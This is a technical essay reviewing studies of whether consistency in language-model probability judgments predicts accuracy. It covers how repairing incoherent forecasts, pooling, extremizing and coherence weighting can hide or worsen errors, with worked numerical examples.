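In one medical study, more consistent models gave less accurate answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something and then judge it, using 12 tests and 491 concepts. In one test, a model writes an invalid example of a concept, then has to judge whether the example is invalid. In another, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to solve it. The researchers call a model self-consistent if its judgment matches what it had set out to produce. This differs from the voting method of the same name.

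Mancoridis and Hitzig then used a list of mistakes that models had made in conversations with patients and that medical experts had confirmed. In one, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The model discusses anxiety at length and mentions emergency care only in case the symptoms get worse. For 49 medical concepts, the researchers measured how often each model repeated these mistakes. Their regression also accounted for each model's score on medical exam questions.

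More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The odds of repeating a mistake roughly triple from chance-level to perfect self-consistency (log-odds coefficient 1.116; p = 0.036 after allowing for dependence between results from the same model). But when the researchers gave each model its own baseline, they found no detectable effect within models (coefficient 0.147; p = 0.66). The results therefore don't show that a hospital already using one of these models could use its consistency on a topic to predict its mistakes on that topic, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

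The difference between models could have several other explanations, and perhaps the most serious is a general tendency to say yes. Ten of the 12 tests end in a yes-or-no question to which "yes" is the consistent answer, so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score on them. The same tendency might lead it to accept a patient's suggestion that the problem is only anxiety. Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for guessing by scoring 50% agreement as zero, but this does not correct for a model that nearly always says yes, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Including the opposite question, where "no" would be consistent, would distinguish a tendency to agree from a stable grasp of the concept.

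Much of the effect also depends on a single test, in which a model must give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then say whether the reasoning is incomplete. Without this test, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer significant between models (p = 0.24). Mancoridis and Hitzig connect the test to the clinical mistakes because both involve leaving out something important. But a model passes by recognizing that its reasoning is incomplete, so if their explanation is right, models that pass should make fewer such mistakes. A model can also fail by giving a complete explanation despite the instructions and then truthfully saying that nothing is missing.

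The choice of mistakes may also distort the comparison between models. According to *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), which compiled the list, the experts reviewed mistakes that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reproduced, so the list leaves out mistakes that only other models make. The comparison also rests on nine models, because Mancoridis and Hitzig had to drop Gemini 3 from the clinical part. GPT-4o, an older model, and Mistral Large did worst on the clinical list, but GPT-4o scored close to the maximum on several consistency tests, while Mistral Large did poorly on some of the same tests.

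The study therefore gives only weak evidence that consistency makes a model dangerous. It gives better evidence that the correlation can switch between positive and negative depending on the kind of consistency, the kind of error and the group of models.

### Errors that two answers share

In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) built 1,000 small simulated worlds to separate the error that two answers share from the disagreement between them. Each world has four groups of cases, and the prompt states each group's size and how likely the observed evidence would be in that group. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability of any event.

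In one world, the four groups contain 67, 85, 9 and 79 cases, and the probability of the evidence in each group is 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2, respectively. Multiplying each count by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, which total 158.5. Given the evidence, an event that covers the first two groups therefore has a probability of 110/158.5, or about 0.694. Jev, an online service that returns probabilities, gave 0.84 for a yes-or-no question and 0.97 for a choice between two options.

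Let p and p′ be two answers about an event with the correct probability q. Their average error is

(|p − q| + |p′ − q|)/2 = |p − p′|/2 + d

where d is the distance from q to the interval between the two answers, and is zero if q lies inside it. In the example, the average error is 0.211. Half the gap between the answers is 0.065, and the remaining 0.146 is the distance from 0.694 to 0.84, by which both answers are too high. Someone who sees only the two answers can be sure of an average error of at least 0.065, but has no way to detect the rest. Across the four systems that Chen and Li tested, disagreement revealed between 11% and 52% of the average error.

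Ranking systems by how consistent their answers are can therefore put a less accurate system first. Jev's two answers differed by 0.194 on average, while those of Kev, a small open model, differed by 0.063. But Kev's average error was larger, at 0.294 compared with Jev's 0.186. Which system looked more consistent also depended on the check. When Chen and Li asked for the probabilities of an event and its negation, Kev's two answers added up to about 1.5 on average, whereas Jev's missed the correct total of 1 by only 0.09.

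Within a system, disagreement between its two answers was still somewhat useful. Chen and Li found that, for two of the systems, including Jev, decisions were better on the half of the worlds where the system's two answers were closest than on a random half. Jev was the only system for which this selection worked better than keeping the answers with the most extreme probabilities. The systems were mostly small and the worlds artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger models. The formula still applies to them because it holds for any two answers about the same event.

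### Consistency between answers and actions

A model can also give probabilities that fit together and then act in ways that don't match them. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on open Metaculus questions, then showed them the market's odds and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a higher probability than the market does should bet on it. No model chose the side that matched its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and in some conditions, some models, including the GPT models, chose the opposite side more than half the time.

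The link between consistency and accuracy depended on the behaviour tested. In a separate task, the models estimated whether a patient had diabetes, then revised the estimate after receiving more measurements. Models whose revisions were closer to Bayes' rule also diagnosed better, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Betting in line with stated probabilities had correlations of 0.11 to 0.64 with performance and −0.46 to 0.25 with calibration. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the negative values may be due to chance. But the study gives no reason to expect a model with well-calibrated forecasts to act on them.

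### Why comparing models does not tell us what happens when one model changes

Most of these studies compare different models at one point in time. Consistency and accuracy can be correlated across models because better training improves each separately. This correlation can help a buyer choose between two models if they resemble those in the study, but a developer can't use it to predict how making one model's answers more consistent will affect their accuracy.

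A pattern across models doesn't always hold within each model, as the medical study found. The same was true of reasoning length in *Latent Coherence*. The two most coherent of its seven models reasoned the least, but within single models the correlation between incoherence and reasoning length ranged from −0.22 to 0.25, so for some models longer reasoning went with more coherent answers.

A model can also become more consistent while becoming either more or less accurate. Suppose it gives 0.9 to an event whose correct probability is 0.9, and 0.2 to the negation. The total is 1.1, so the model fails the negation check. If it learns to give the negation 0.1, it passes, and its expected Brier score improves from 0.095 to 0.09. It would also pass by answering 0.5 to both questions, but its score would worsen to 0.25. Both changes score equally on the check, so training a model on the check alone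 would not favour the more accurate answers.

Only an experiment that changes one model's consistency and then measures its accuracy can settle the question. Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Serious violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They couldn't measure accuracy because they had no outcomes to compare the answers with. Paleka and colleagues had outcomes for their study, in which they adjusted a model's forecasts to fit together. The adjusted forecasts passed the targeted checks more often but were not reliably more accurate.

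## What happens when contradictory forecasts are adjusted to fit together?

The simplest way to adjust contradictory forecasts is projection onto the nearest coherent ones, which takes one line of arithmetic for an event and its negation. If a model gives the event a probability of p and the negation a probability of q, projection changes them to

p′ = (1 + p − q)/2 and q′ = (1 − p + q)/2

Only the difference between p and q affects the result. Their sum, which shows whether they conflicted, drops out.

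| Forecasts (event, negation) | Sum | After projection | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.57 |

After projection, nobody can tell a forecaster who found the evidence balanced from one who would apparently say yes to either question.

A developer could keep a record of the difference by storing one extra number, the excess s = p + q − 1, next to the result. Anyone could then recover the original forecast as p′ + s/2. The residual is the size of s divided by √2, so it contains the same information except for whether the original forecasts added up to more or less than 1.

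### What the size of a contradiction can reveal

The residual is worth keeping only if it says something about the quality of the forecasts. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give one reason why it might. They borrow a model from psychology in which a judge estimates a probability by simulating a few cases and counting how often the event happens. The judge then combines the count with a prior expectation centred on 0.5. If the event happens in x of N simulated cases, and β is the strength of the prior, the judge's answer is

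(x + β)/(N + 2β)

With β = 1 and two simulated cases, the only possible answers are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the event's underlying probability is θ, the answer averages

N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

so the fewer cases the judge simulates, the closer the answers stay to 0.5.

This pull towards 0.5 creates contradictions even when the underlying probabilities are perfectly coherent. Suppose they are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A", and 0.5 for "A or B", so that the first two add up to the third. With two simulated cases per question, the average answers are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.50, so the first two add up to 0.25 more than the third. With ten cases per question, the excess shrinks to 0.08. On this account, a large contradiction suggests that the answers were based on few simulated cases.

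An event and its negation behave differently. The prior raises one answer by as much as it lowers the other, so the two add up to 1 on average, however few cases the judge simulates. Individual sums still vary randomly around 1, unless the judge simulates nothing, like the forecaster who always says 50%. A small residual on the negation check can therefore come from a careful judge or from one who simulated nothing.

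Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two LLaMA 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics. The models' deviations from the rules of probability followed the same pattern as people's, and within each family the larger model deviated less. Answers to a repeated question varied most when their average was near 0.5, which also fits the account. But a rival account, in which noise corrupts each simulated case, explains these patterns too. Nobody has shown that language models do anything like counting simulated cases.

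The account also does not establish whether the underlying probabilities are right. If they are coherent but mistaken, more simulation only reproduces the mistake more exactly. Some contradictions have other causes. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, made a model up to ten times less coherent with irrelevant remarks. In that case, the residual shows that the answer depends on something it should not.

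### Why repaired forecasts pass an audit

Contradictions can prove that a system is miscalibrated. Measuring calibration normally requires outcomes, but *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows how much an auditor can prove without them. If a system's answers to related questions can't all match how often the events happen, the auditor can use the answers alone to calculate a minimum calibration error, which Kato calls a certificate. The true error may be larger, so a certificate of zero proves nothing about the system's calibration.

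In one of Kato's examples, each case belongs to exactly one of three categories, and a system always gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. These add up to 1.3, but the categories' frequencies must add up to 1, so the probabilities differ from the frequencies by at least 0.3 in total, or an average of 0.1 per category. Suppose the real frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

| | Probabilities | Certificate | Average distance from the frequencies | Average squared distance |
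|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.057 |
| After projection | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.047 |

Projection reduces the squared error, as the theorem guarantees, by about 18%, but it also removes all of the inconsistency that served as a warning. The calibration error, measured as a plain distance, rises. The repair changes the first category's probability, which was exactly right, to a wrong value. It also assigns zero probability to the third category, which occurs in a fifth of all cases.

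Kato also computed certificates for real systems that sort news articles and encyclopedia entries into categories. All seven combinations of system and data set had positive certificates, from 0.029 to 0.194. Using the correct labels, Kato estimated the actual calibration errors at 0.050 to 0.217. Each certificate was between about half and nine tenths of the corresponding estimate, so contradictions alone revealed a large part of the error. If the developers of these systems had projected the answers first, the certificates would have been zero and much of the error would have remained, so an auditor needs the original answers.

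### Which of the forecasts is wrong?

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one. Projection adjusts all the contradictory answers without identifying which are wrong. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with their two election forecasts, 0.40 for a win by at least 1% of the vote and 0.50 for a win by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.45 for both.

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30. The first forecast was exactly right, so projection makes it worse, but the second moves closer to the truth, and the total squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.040 to 0.025. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve, and the total falls from 0.020 to 0.005. The total drops by 0.015 in both cases, so knowing the size of the improvement is not enough to tell whether the first forecast got better or worse.

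Kato proves a general version of this point. If a user cares about a single question whose answer is neither certain nor impossible, no rule that changes the forecast without using outcomes is guaranteed to avoid raising its expected Brier score. The original forecast might be exactly the right probability, and then any change raises the expected squared error by the square of the change. In the election, moving from 0.40 to 0.45 would add 0.0025. Projection is guaranteed to improve the total score because the two forecasts can't both be right, but the first one still could be.

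The adjusted forecasts also imply something neither original did. If the candidate is as likely to win by at least 5% as by at least 1%, there is no chance of a 3% win. Nobody who follows elections would believe that, and the forecaster had found no evidence for it. Projection moves the two forecasts only until they stop contradicting each other, so resolving a conflict of this kind always leaves them equal.

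### Fitting forecasts to a check

These examples show what can go wrong with a repair, but we need experiments to learn what usually happens. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster around GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. To answer a question, the system writes a related one, such as its negation, and asks GPT-4o mini to forecast both. It then calculates the coherent prices at which a trader would earn the largest guaranteed profit against those forecasts, and returns the new price for the original question. The researchers applied this process up to four times in a row. The table gives the results for the news questions after four rounds.

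| Check used for the adjustment | Failures on that check | Average violation over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6%, 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Adjusting forecasts to pass the negation check greatly improved their results on that check, but made them less accurate and, over the ten checks as a whole, more contradictory. A developer who tested only negation would have missed this. Failures on the rule for "A and B" rose from 20% to 65%, and the average violation of the conditional probability check doubled.

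Adjusting forecasts to satisfy the expected evidence check reduced failures on that check the least, but it gave the best Brier score. Negating a question produces nearly the same question, whereas each round of the expected evidence method introduces a new event B that might bear on A, and the model estimates how likely A would be with and without B. Paleka and colleagues therefore expected this version to improve accuracy, but they found no clear evidence that it did, and they report no reliable gains for the method as a whole. Cost limited the experiment to three checks. Applying all ten takes 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

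### Reading the reasons behind the numbers

Yuan and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a more recent model, GPT-5.1, which could search the web but only for pages published before each question's release. For every question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones: the negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of events in which each implies the next. The groups averaged about seven questions, and GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, giving a probability and its reasoning.

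The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to act as a supervisor that reads all the questions, forecasts and reasoning in a group and revises the forecasts. Its training gave roughly equal weight to the Brier score on past questions, a penalty for contradictions and a penalty for moving far from the original forecasts. On 1,587 test questions from ForecastBench, the supervisor lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares it with several alternatives, in order of accuracy. Violations of sums occur when the probabilities of an event and its negation, or of a full set of alternatives, don't add up to 1. Violations of order occur when an event gets a higher probability than another event it implies.

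| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained supervisor, no penalty for contradictions | −9.69% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained supervisor | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained supervisor, ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.88% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.57% | −42% | −53% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, with the reasoning | −5.83% | −18% | −2% |
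| Projection | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained supervisor, without the reasoning | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, without the reasoning | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |

How many contradictions a method removed had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. The two methods that removed every contradiction were among the three least accurate, and one of them made the forecasts less accurate. In that method, GPT-5.1 received the questions, the numerical forecasts and the rules, and was told to use its judgment and avoid arbitrary changes. It satisfied all the rules but worsened the Brier score by almost 4%. When it also saw the reasoning behind the forecasts, it improved the score by almost 6% but left most of the contradictions in place. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

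Of the two trained supervisors, the one without the reasoning still removed most of the contradictions, but it improved accuracy by only 2.67%, about the same as projection, compared with 9.32% for the one with the reasoning. Both had trained on the same outcomes, so practice on past questions doesn't explain the difference. Other adjustments that used only numbers did no better. Pulling each forecast towards its group's average improved the Brier score by 0.88%, and pushing forecasts away from 0.5 worsened it by 1.68%.

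Yuan and colleagues suggest how the reasoning could help in the election example. The forecaster may have reached 0.40 by considering how the party chooses its nominee, and 0.50 by considering the economy and the polls. A supervisor that reads both may notice that the second forecast leaves out the risk that the candidate never gets the nomination, and lower that one. If the reasoning had shown that the first forecast rested on an outdated poll, the supervisor could have raised the first instead. Projection would return 0.45 for both forecasts in either case, because it depends only on the numbers. Any repair can be tested by changing the evidence behind the forecasts while keeping the forecasts the same. If the result never changes, the repair uses no information about which forecast to trust.

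Yuan and colleagues conclude that they need the related questions, the penalty and the reasoning together to achieve both coherence and accuracy. Their case is convincing for coherence, but for accuracy their comparisons support only the reasoning. Neither dropping the penalty nor replacing the related questions with ten runs of the same question made a significant difference to the Brier score. Even the plain average of ten runs was not significantly less accurate than the supervisor. More evidence improved the forecasts, whether or not it came from a contradiction.

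The data also help to explain why adjusting to the negation check can backfire. On the original questions, the forecaster's Brier score was 0.1517. On their negations it was 0.1765, although a forecast for the negation is simply a forecast for the same event turned around. The average squared difference between the two versions was 0.0468. Averaging them would therefore have given a Brier score of

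(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 ≈ 0.1524

This score is much better than the score on the negations but slightly worse than the score on the original questions. The guaranteed gain in the total would have come entirely from the negations, which existed only for the check. Full projection improved the score on the original questions, but it also used the alternatives and the ladders. The theorem did not guarantee that improvement, because it covers each whole group, while the reported Brier score counts only the original question.

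### Whose view of the world does the repair impose?

Some forecasts obey every law of probability and still make no sense together. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an agent that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. The Austria forecast is the lower of the two, as it should be, so projection would change nothing. But together the forecasts imply a 7-in-8 chance that if Russia invades another European country, it will invade Austria. A sensible repair raises the first number a little and lowers the second a lot.

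FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, uses a repair of this kind in its own. A reviewing model reads an agent's forecasts, groups related questions into themes, forms a "house view" on each theme, and revises forecasts that don't fit it. The company tested the repair on nine agents that had each answered 1,430 questions. The outcomes were already known, but the agents could search only a frozen copy of the web from before the events.

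Agents whose forecasts needed less adjustment tended to be more accurate. The forecasts of the agent built on Claude Opus 5 moved by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question, the least of the nine agents, and were the most accurate. Those of the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 moved the most, by 2.04 points, and were the least accurate. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Opus 5's training data extend close to the dates of the questions, so it might have memorized some outcomes. FutureSearch tested for this and found no sign of it, but treats that agent's ranking as provisional.

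The repair also improved the Brier scores of all nine agents. The gains were small, from 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four were statistically significant. Agents whose forecasts changed more tended to gain more, as we would expect if the repair corrects real faults. Still, the company is reporting on its own product and has a commercial interest in showing that the repair works.

The repair also may not measure consistency. No law of probability makes an invasion of Austria unlikely, so the reviewing model has to use what it knows about Russia and Austria, and it replaces the agent's view with its own. The number of points it moves depends partly on how far the agent disagrees with the reviewer. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents that share its opinions will need little repair and will also be accurate, even if their forecasts fit together no better than those of other agents. The repair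 may also make the nine sets of forecasts more alike, because one reviewer revises them all.

A single false premise can produce forecasts that are reasonable one by one and fit together but are still wrong, although FutureSearch argues that such forecasts would take effort to produce because their errors would have to be coordinated. An agent that wrongly believes a ceasefire has collapsed will misjudge troop movements, sanctions and oil prices in the same direction, and each forecast will support the others. If the reviewing model shares that belief, it will leave these forecasts unchanged and may revise one that conflicts with the belief.

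A control experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the reviewing model each forecast without the related ones and letting it make any revision. If accuracy improved as much as before, the gain came from the second review and had little to do with consistency. In the closest comparison so far, Yuan and colleagues gave their supervisor ten runs of a single question instead of a group of related questions, and it kept almost all of its gain in accuracy.

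## What is lost when several judgments are combined into one?

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the plain average of ten runs was not significantly less accurate than the trained supervisor, and computing the average required no related questions or logical rules. Averaging is the most popular way to pool forecasts, and it usually beats a forecast picked at random. But the pooled number doesn't show how far apart the forecasts were, which someone who could look for more information needs to know. It also doesn't show whether the forecasts rested on the same evidence, and without knowing that, we can't tell whether the pooled number is even roughly right.

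### Two kinds of average

The linear pool is the ordinary average of N forecasts:

p = (p₁ + … + p_N)/N

The logarithmic pool first converts each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), so that 0.8 becomes 4 to 1. It then takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives the pooled odds:

p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × p_N/(1 − p_N)]^(1/N)

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.99 have a linear pool of 0.745 and a logarithmic pool of about 0.91, because the logarithmic pool gives more weight to forecasts near 0 and 1. If one forecast is 0, the logarithmic pool is 0 unless another forecast is 1, so a single overconfident model can determine the result regardless of the other forecasts.

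Which pool is better depends on how the forecasters arrived at their numbers. Hess and Levine describe a case that favours the linear pool. Suppose one forecaster has watched 10 trials of a repeatable event and seen it happen twice, and another has watched 90 different trials and seen it happen 45 times. They report 0.2 and 0.5. Together they have seen 47 successes in 100 trials, so the best estimate is 0.47, the average of their forecasts weighted by the number of trials. The unweighted average is 0.35. To reach the best estimate, the person pooling the forecasts has to know how much evidence each one rests on, which the forecasts alone don't show.

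Both pools turn forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 into 0.5, the same result as for two forecasts of 0.5. Suppose a shipping company is deciding whether to send a ship through a strait that may close. A detour costs $40,000 and a trapped ship costs $100,000. If the probability of closure is 0.5, using the strait has an expected cost of $50,000, so the company should take the detour.

If the forecasters said 0.1 and 0.9, however, the company should ask for their reasons before it decides. Suppose it thinks that one of them is right and that each is equally likely to be. If 0.1 is right, the ship can use the strait at an expected cost of $10,000. If 0.9 is right, it should take the detour for $40,000. The average is $25,000, compared with $40,000 for taking the detour without knowing who is right, so finding out is worth up to $15,000. If both forecasters said 0.5, finding out who is right would be worth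 nothing. A company that sees only the pooled number can't tell which situation it is in.

### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated unless the forecasts are identical or one of them gets all the weight. The average tends to be underconfident, with probabilities too close to the middle of the scale.

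Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each have a clue that points the right way 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the clue, and is perfectly calibrated. When both give 0.8, the average is 0.8, but the event happens in about 94% of those cases (0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²)). Averaging still improves the expected Brier score from 0.160 for either forecaster alone to 0.131, but a forecaster who used both clues would score 0.118.

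A short calculation shows where the underconfidence comes from. If a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome, which measures how far the two move together, equals its own variance. For the average m of two calibrated forecasts p₁ and p₂, the two quantities differ:

Cov(m, Y) − Var(m) = E[(p₁ − p₂)²]/4

The right side is positive unless the two forecasts always match, so the average varies too little from case to case. The shortfall is a quarter of the average squared disagreement. In the example it is 0.029, compared with a covariance of 0.09. A developer who has reason to think the individual forecasts are calibrated can calculate the shortfall before any outcomes are known, but only if they kept those forecasts and not just the averages.

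Whether we should correct for this depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) compares two explanations. In the first, everyone estimates the same underlying probability with random errors, which averaging cancels. In the second, forecasters differ because they use different information. For instance, two people may watch the same campaign speech, one judging the candidate by the content and the other by the audience's reaction.

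Satopää and colleagues find the first explanation implausible for human experts, because it implies that they all apply the same method to the same data and make many small mistakes. It is a better fit for ten runs of one language model on the same prompt. The second explanation fits a group of AI agents that each searched the web and found different documents.

If the second explanation is right, the ideal forecast would use all the information that any forecaster had. The probabilities alone usually aren't enough to reconstruct it. Part of the loss therefore occurs before pooling, when each forecaster reduces the evidence to a number. The supervisor in Yuan and colleagues' study avoided some of that loss by reading the reasoning behind the forecasts.

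### What five forecasts of 0.7 can mean

Five forecasts of 0.7 have a pool of 0.7, whether linear or logarithmic. If all five forecasters read the same report, that is the right answer. If each has independent evidence, Bayes' rule says to multiply the effects of the evidence:

final odds = prior odds × (odds₁/prior odds) × … × (odds₅/prior odds)

The prior odds are those that everyone would have given before seeing any evidence. The answer can be very different from 0.7.

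| What the five forecasts rest on | Probability before the evidence | Probability the forecasts support |
|---|---|---|
| The same evidence | Any | 0.70 |
| Independent evidence | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Independent evidence | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Independent evidence | 0.9 | 0.01 |

In the last row, each forecaster has found something that lowered their probability from 0.9 to 0.7. Five separate findings like this are strong evidence against the event, even though every forecaster still considers it likely.

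Forecasters often correct an average by extremizing it, which means pushing it towards 0 or 1. A common method raises the pooled odds to a power, a, greater than 1. With a = 2, a pooled forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.84, and with a = 5 it becomes 0.99, as in the second row. Satopää and colleagues show that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that extremizing should move a forecast away from the prior probability, which is not always towards the nearer end of the scale. In the last row, the forecast of 0.7 should move down, but the usual method would push it up.

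*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives two reasons why averages of human forecasts need this correction. First, random errors near the ends of the scale mostly move forecasts towards the middle. A forecaster who should say 0.97 can be too high by at most 0.03 but too low by much more, so errors pull the average towards 0.5. The median forecast doesn't have this problem. Second, each forecaster knows she has seen only part of the evidence, so she stays cautious. Her caution is reasonable for a single forecast, but the group has more evidence than any one member. As a result, the median and the logarithmic pool are also not extreme enough.

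In practice, extremizing has worked well for human experts. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula with one adjustable parameter on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and the formula did better than several widely used methods. A forum post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, objects that extremizing gives the analyst an extra number to choose. Analysts usually choose a value that would have worked on past questions, and it may not suit the next group of forecasters.

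Extremizing a combined forecast can do a lot of harm when the judgments behind it share evidence. Suppose five runs of one model rest on the same evidence and 0.70 is the correct probability. Extremizing to 0.99 raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50%. Using five different models may not be much safer, since models often share errors. A reader who sees only the 0.99 also can't tell whether the evidence was independent or the analyst merely assumed that it was.

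### What averaging does for AI forecasters

Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem starts from calibrated forecasts, but language models are often overconfident. When they are, averaging can improve calibration by pulling extreme forecasts towards the middle. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, measured how much averaging helps on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They also trained a calibrator, a small model that reads a question and one initial forecast and returns a corrected forecast. The table gives the Brier scores.

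| Model | One forecast | Average of several runs | Trained calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.143 (3 runs) | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.151 (10 runs) | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.143 (10 runs) | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.169 (10 runs) | 0.137 |

Averaging improved every model's score, but most of the calibration error remained. For Claude Sonnet 4, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell only from 0.104 to 0.100, while the calibrator's gap was 0.027. Extremizing these averages, which means pushing them closer to 0 or 1, would probably have made them worse. A correction developed for cautious human experts should therefore be tested on language models before it is used on them. These models are now old, and newer ones may be underconfident instead.

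The calibrator also reports how uncertain its forecast is by returning a distribution over possible probabilities, built from curves called beta distributions. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but the first has a standard deviation of about 0.07 and the second has one of 0.20. A user who sees the second would know that 0.6 is a rough estimate. The calibrator can also combine several curves to represent opinion divided between 0.1 and 0.9.

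A model can't learn to report this spread from outcomes alone, because the score for a single yes-or-no outcome depends only on the mean. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, so they receive the same score whatever happens. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator on the distribution of human forecasts for each question.

Of the three signs of uncertainty compared with the actual errors, the calibrator's spread followed the errors most closely. The variance between repeated runs was the next most informative. It separated good forecasts from bad ones, except among the most uncertain questions. The models' own statements of confidence were of little use.

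The calibrator predicts that spread from the question and the initial forecast, without using the repeated runs. It has learned how widely human opinion is likely to vary, though for the Polymarket questions, changes in the market price over time stood in for variation in opinion. The spread therefore doesn't measure the model's own disagreement, and it could be wide when ten runs agreed or narrow when they conflicted. A user would want to see both the spread and the runs.

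### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

A pool can also weight forecasters unequally. If forecasters have answered several related questions, we can give more weight to those whose own answers are consistent with each other, even if we don't know how accurate they were in the past.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) gives the example of two influenza experts. Amira assigns a probability of 0.5 to the next pandemic occurring in 2019 and 0.1 to it not occurring then. Benito assigns 0.2 and 0.6. Projection, which replaces each pair with the nearest pair that sums to 1, raises Amira's forecast for 2019 to 0.7 and Benito's to 0.3, and the average is 0.5. Someone who sees only that average can't tell that the experts disagreed or that each was incoherent.

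Amira's probabilities fall short of 1 by 0.4 and Benito's by 0.2. If we weight the experts in inverse proportion to these gaps, Benito gets two thirds of the weight and the pooled forecast drops to 0.43.

The method of repair also matters. Instead of projecting, we could divide each expert's two probabilities by their sum. Amira's forecast then becomes 0.83 and Benito's 0.25, which average to 0.54. But if we average the original numbers first, we get 0.35 for both possibilities, and dividing by the sum gives 0.5. The experts' views are the same in both cases, and only the order of the two steps differs.

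Research on coherence weighting began with the limits of simple averaging, which works best when every expert is coherent and answers every question. As *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* notes, real experts may be incoherent and leave questions unanswered. One solution is to find the coherent set of probabilities closest to all the experts' estimates. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* adds weights based on two measures of each judge's credibility. In a test on almost half a million estimates that about 16,000 judges made for the 2008 US presidential election, the weighted version was significantly more accurate than the unweighted one.

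*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* applies coherence weighting to single events, basing each forecaster's weight on how coherent their answers to related questions are. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports that earlier work found benefits both from making forecasts coherent and from weighting forecasters by coherence.

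Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found support for two explanations of these benefits. One is that accuracy can depend on following the rules of coherence, as when a problem requires combining evidence by Bayes' rule. The other is that coherence can be a sign that a judge knows the subject. They also found that the method sometimes lowers accuracy, especially in what they call its most biased forms.

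This could happen with the forecaster who always says 50%. Its gap is zero, so if it joined Amira and Benito, weighting each forecaster in inverse proportion to the gap would give it all the weight. The evidence above comes from people, few of whom always answer 50%, so it may not apply to language models.

### When a majority contradicts itself

Votes lose information in a different way, because each judge has to answer yes or no. Suppose an insurer has three models check a claim. The insurer should pay if the policy covers the damage (p) and the customer filed in time (q).

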